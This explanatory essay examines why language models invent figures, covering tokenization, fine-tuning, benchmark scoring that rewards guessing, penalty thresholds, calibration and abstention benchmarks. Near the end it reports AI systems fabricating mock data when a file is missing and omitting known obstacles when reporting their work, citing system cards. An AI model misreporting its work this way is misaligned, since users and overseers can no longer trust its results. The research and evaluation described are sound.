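Digit tokenization accounts for a different kind of mistake. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) surveys failures on very simple tasks, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, and attributes them partly to tokenizers that split numbers into pieces that don't reflect the numbers' size. Some developers have changed how their tokenizers split numbers. Llama 3, for example, uses fixed groups of three digits.

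Poor tokenization can explain why a model misreads or miscalculates a number in its input, but not why it invents a number that isn't there. Li and Liu's original model had the same tokenizer as their fine-tuned versions, but it invented an amount in only one of the 120 summaries of texts without absolute figures. The version trained on language tasks did so in 116.

Rare facts can't explain that increase either, because the models only had to summarise the text they received. The fine-tuning trained the models to predict example answers and didn't reward guessing, though such rewards may be an important cause of invented figures in commercial chatbots. The most likely cause of the increase is the content of the examples.

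For an ordinary chatbot, the causes are harder to separate. Invented figures should be less common for quantities that appear on more pages if rare facts are the main cause, and should become more common during post-training if rewards are. Asking a finished chatbot for the market size of a fictional product can't distinguish these causes from each other or from a habit learned from dummy figures, because all three could produce a plausible number. Only comparing models trained with and without the defective figures would isolate the effect of those figures.

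## How post-training and scoring affect answers when a number is missing

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which can strengthen or reverse habits learned from web text. For example, a model that learned to write "xx" from sales pages can lose that habit if developers reward it for giving numbers. Post-training can also teach a model that fills every number slot to reply that it has no figure.

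The constructed market example shows how this could happen. The pretrained model gives a number for 70% of unseen markets, and 1% of those numbers are right. Suppose a developer then uses reinforcement learning, with one point for a correct figure and nothing for any other response. A number scores 0.01 points on average and a mask scores zero. Common forms of reinforcement learning make a response more probable if it scores above the model's average, which is 0.007 points here, so the training would make numbers more common. With enough training, the masks would disappear, as if the developer had deleted the masked pages before pretraining.

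If a wrong figure scored −3 points instead, a number would average −2.96 points and a mask would still score zero. The same method would then train the model to leave the number out.

### Right-or-wrong marking

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing. A right-or-wrong test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining unless *p* is zero.

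Suppose two models have each learned 60 of the 100 figures in a test. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. The first scores 60 and the second scores 64, although the second also gives 36 false figures.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. The tenth, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10, but it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers compete on such benchmarks, so Kalai and colleagues expect new hallucination tests to help little while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

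This is an argument about incentives. The 2025 paper doesn't train two models under different scoring rules to measure how much the rules matter.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It guessed anyway, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. The real date is in autumn. Three different answers are a sign of low confidence by the repeated-sampling measure that Nakkiran and colleagues used, yet each reply was an exact date.

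### The confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. For a chosen threshold *t*, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives

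*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*

Answering therefore beats abstaining only if *p* is greater than *t*.

If the confidence threshold *t* is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at about 67%.

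The table shows the expected score for answering at several levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −0.98 | −2.96 | −8.90 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

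Some exams for people similarly penalize wrong answers, such as India's JEE entrance exam and, formerly, the American SAT. Hallucination researchers had used penalties before, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that an unstated penalty forces every developer to guess how cautious a model should be. With a stated penalty, one model could do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

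The rule works only if the model's confidence matches how often its answers are true. Suppose a model is 80% confident in a group of answers, but only half of them are true. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would answer all those questions and lose an average of one point on each.

A tester can check whether a model adapts to different confidence thresholds by asking the same questions at each threshold and comparing how often the model is right and wrong. Kalai and colleagues call a model that adapts correctly "behaviorally calibrated". Such a model doesn't have to state percentages, and it can meet a high threshold by giving a less specific answer. For example, it might be only 1% sure that a market is worth US$410 million but 90% sure that it is worth between US$50 million and US$5 billion.

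### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early and much-cited sign that post-training can damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is several generations old, but Nakkiran and colleagues and the 2026 comparison of six models found the same tendency in newer ones.

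One response is to reward calibration during training. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues on training models to reason about their uncertainty. A standard way to score stated confidence is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected Brier score is

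*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The average score is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated confidence *c* equals *p*, the chance of being right. For a market figure with a 1% chance of being right, stating 1% confidence gives an average score of about 0.01, while stating 90% gives about 0.80.

This kind of reward doesn't necessarily teach a model to abstain. Suppose an answer earns one point if it is correct, minus the Brier score, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model has probability *p* of being correct and reports *p* as its confidence, its expected reward for answering is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is slightly above zero even when the answer is almost certainly wrong. The model would learn to invent a growth rate and add that it is 1% confident. That is honest if the user sees the 1%, but the warning can be lost when someone copies the number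 into a report.

### Questions that lack a needed value

Sometimes a question leaves out a number needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply points out that the weight is missing, and it can still explain how to calculate the dose.

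The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. To make some of these questions, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from standard mathematics and science tests and deleted everything before the final question, including the numbers needed to solve it. Their main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. A small language model judged the responses and was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

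Models abstained on almost all of one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but on almost none of the questions in a medical set that called for abstention. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, even when Kirichenko and colleagues compared Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models tended to abstain more on mathematics problems with missing information, but less on questions about facts that had changed since training.

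The researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of open models saved at successive stages of post-training, to find out what each stage contributes. Training on example answers and then on preferences between answers improved abstention in most situations. But the models abstained less often when the context lacked a necessary detail, with a sharp drop after training on example answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, then reduced abstention overall.

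Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that few of the example answers were to questions with missing details. If so, the effect resembles that of deleting masked pages before pretraining, because a model that always receives the numbers it needs gets no training in saying that one is missing. Part of the drop could also come from the scoring, because a base model often rambles instead of answering, and the judge may have counted some of that as abstention.

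Two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from, and they often made up the missing information. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can detect internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. This suggests that part of the problem is that models answer even when they detect that information is missing. In AbstentionBench, an instruction describing when not to answer raised recall for both kinds of model without making them abstain much more often on questions they should have answered.

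AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its comparison of training stages is still informative, but its scores are a poor guide to current models.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent scores on questions that have an answer the model may not have learned. The benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law and health. The models can't search the web, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

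The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer costs one point, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident.

One benchmark question requires the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer, 24.8, earns a point, and a wrong answer such as 28.0 loses one. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct and earns nothing, the same as admitting uncertainty. The scoring therefore discourages wrong figures without rewarding useful approximations.

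Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer fully correctly. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, one of the two highest shares, but its hallucination rate was 81%.

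A year later, scores were much higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 46. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores, so the improvement would probably be even larger on the original questions.

Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but it still guesses a lot. Its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, which is roughly 69% of the questions it didn't get right (its hallucination rate). Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its score implies about 59% correct answers and 5% wrong ones.

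The table applies other penalties to the same answers.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher under right-or-wrong marking but lower under every penalty in the table. The comparison is hypothetical, since either model might have abstained more if its instructions had stated a higher penalty.

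Some rankings now include penalties of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience among the tests in the company's main index of model intelligence. Another of the company's indexes includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, with an option to decline to answer. Humanity's Last Exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know" in the survey by Kalai and colleagues. These changes come from a single company, so they don't show that scoring has changed across the field.

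### Abstaining too much

A model can avoid false figures by never giving any, but it would then be useless. AA-Omniscience can still rank such a model highly. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero, which would have placed it fourth of 36 at launch.

None of the models abstained on every question. The lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. The best score is now 54, so a model that always abstained would score far below the leading models.

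A cautious model can withhold many answers it would have gotten right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the current version, at 4%, but isn't among the top three by score. Its score is therefore at most 46, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for Fable 5.1. The rates don't show whether Argon knew less or withheld answers it could have given.

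How often a model should decline to answer depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong figure does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer when its confidence is above *k*/(1 + *k*). Someone sketching business ideas may be happy with a figure that is probably wrong but roughly the right size. For an investor, a wrong figure might do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, which gives a threshold of 90%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a general test can't account for the harm a mistake would do in each case, but argue that even arbitrary thresholds are useful if the instructions state them.

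A model can decline to give one number and still answer the rest of a request. For example, a chatbot asked about the signal peptide market can list the manufacturers, describe the products and say that it has no reliable figure for the market's size. Kirichenko and colleagues count such partial answers as abstentions. They found that the models they tested rarely abstained when they should have answered, so excessive caution was a smaller problem at that time than failing to abstain.

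### When the page itself has a mask

Masked figures can also reach a model after training, when a chatbot searches the web or a user uploads a document. Suppose someone asks for the growth rate of the signal peptide market, and the search returns the sales page with its "CAGR of xx%". The chatbot could respond in four ways:

- report that the page withholds the growth rate
- give an estimate, with a range and a clear statement that it is a guess
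- look for the figure in another source
- invent a rate, such as 5.2%, and attribute it to the page

If the user wants a summary of the page, the chatbot should say that the growth rate is missing or leave it out, because a figure from elsewhere would misrepresent the page. If the user wants the growth rate itself, searching further makes sense, but another page may contain a dummy figure, so the chatbot should name its source. An estimate is useful only if its range reflects the chatbot's real uncertainty. If the chatbot has no information about the market, a range of 5.1% to 5.3% is as misleading as 5.2%.

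Sometimes the chatbot can calculate the missing number. If the seller of the baijiu report had masked its growth rate, anyone could recover it from the market sizes for 2022 and 2029:

(117894.41 / 95210)^(1/7) − 1 = 3.10%

This only recovers the seller's own figure and doesn't show that the forecast is right.

The same applies to tables. If a company reports total sales of $410 million, with $160 million in North America, $120 million in Europe, $40 million in the rest of the world and a blank for Asia, the missing figure should be $90 million. If two figures are missing, only their sum can be calculated. A blank can also mean zero, "not applicable" or a value that was lost when software converted the document, so the chatbot should say that the cell is empty and give any figure it calculates.

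*Sufficient Context* (2024), a Google study, examined retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the question. When the passages didn't contain enough information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Giving them passages also made them abstain less overall. A detailed sales page might also make models abstain less, since it describes a market at length but leaves out the numbers.

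But the models also answered many questions correctly when the passages didn't contain enough information, presumably from what they had learned in training. Requiring a chatbot to abstain whenever a page has a masked number would therefore prevent some correct answers.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models separately on missing and misleading information. For each question, the models receive five passages and are asked to answer or abstain and to state their confidence. In one condition, none of the passages contains the answer, much as a masked page lacks the growth rate. In another, one passage has a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, much like a page with a dummy figure, and the other four don't contain the answer.

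As the title states, telling the models to abstain fails in the second case. The test is hard because none of the other passages gives the correct answer. To pass, a model would need to have learned that answer in training or detect that the false one doesn't fit the surrounding text. It probably couldn't do either for the size of an obscure market.

Other results suggest that both training and the task affect how models respond to missing information. When a text contained no amounts, Mistral-7B almost never added any to its summary until Li and Liu fine-tuned it on financial examples. In Amsalem and Berger's test with hidden email addresses, at most 18 of the 1,500 replies were abstentions, but most of the addresses were recoverable, so attempting an answer was usually reasonable.

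These studies cover missing information in general, and models may respond differently to masked numbers. An "xx" is a more obvious gap than a passage that doesn't mention the growth rate, so it may be easier for a model to report. A blank before "million" is easier to overlook than an "xx".

### Placeholders and mock data

A placeholder in a model's output is honest if it tells the reader that a figure is missing. If a user asks for a draft report and the model can't find last year's sales, "[figure not available]" is a good answer because the user won't mistake it for a real number.

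The wording still has to be accurate. "Not available" would be misleading if the model hadn't searched for the figure or had failed to open the file containing it. With "not in the uploaded file" or "could not open sales.csv", the user would know what to do next.

A model can also invent numbers honestly. A developer who asks for a sample dashboard needs realistic values to see whether the columns line up, and knows they are fake. But if a user asks for a chart of real sales and the model, unable to find the file, makes up twelve monthly totals, the chart is deceptive. The "mock data" label has to appear on the chart itself, because someone who sees only the chart won't read a comment in the code. If the user publishes the chart without a label, a crawler may collect the invented totals for the next training set.

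Scoring can also encourage this behaviour. If an automatic grader checks only whether the program runs and produces a chart, a program that uses made-up sales figures passes, while a response that reports the missing file fails. A better test would remove the file and give credit for reporting that it is missing.

OpenAI tests for related behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that prevents a model from completing its work.

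OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the system card's summary that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

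A model that doesn't mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, hasn't necessarily invented data, because it may have found a legitimate way around the problem. But the user can't tell whether a number in the result came from the file, another source or a guess. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.
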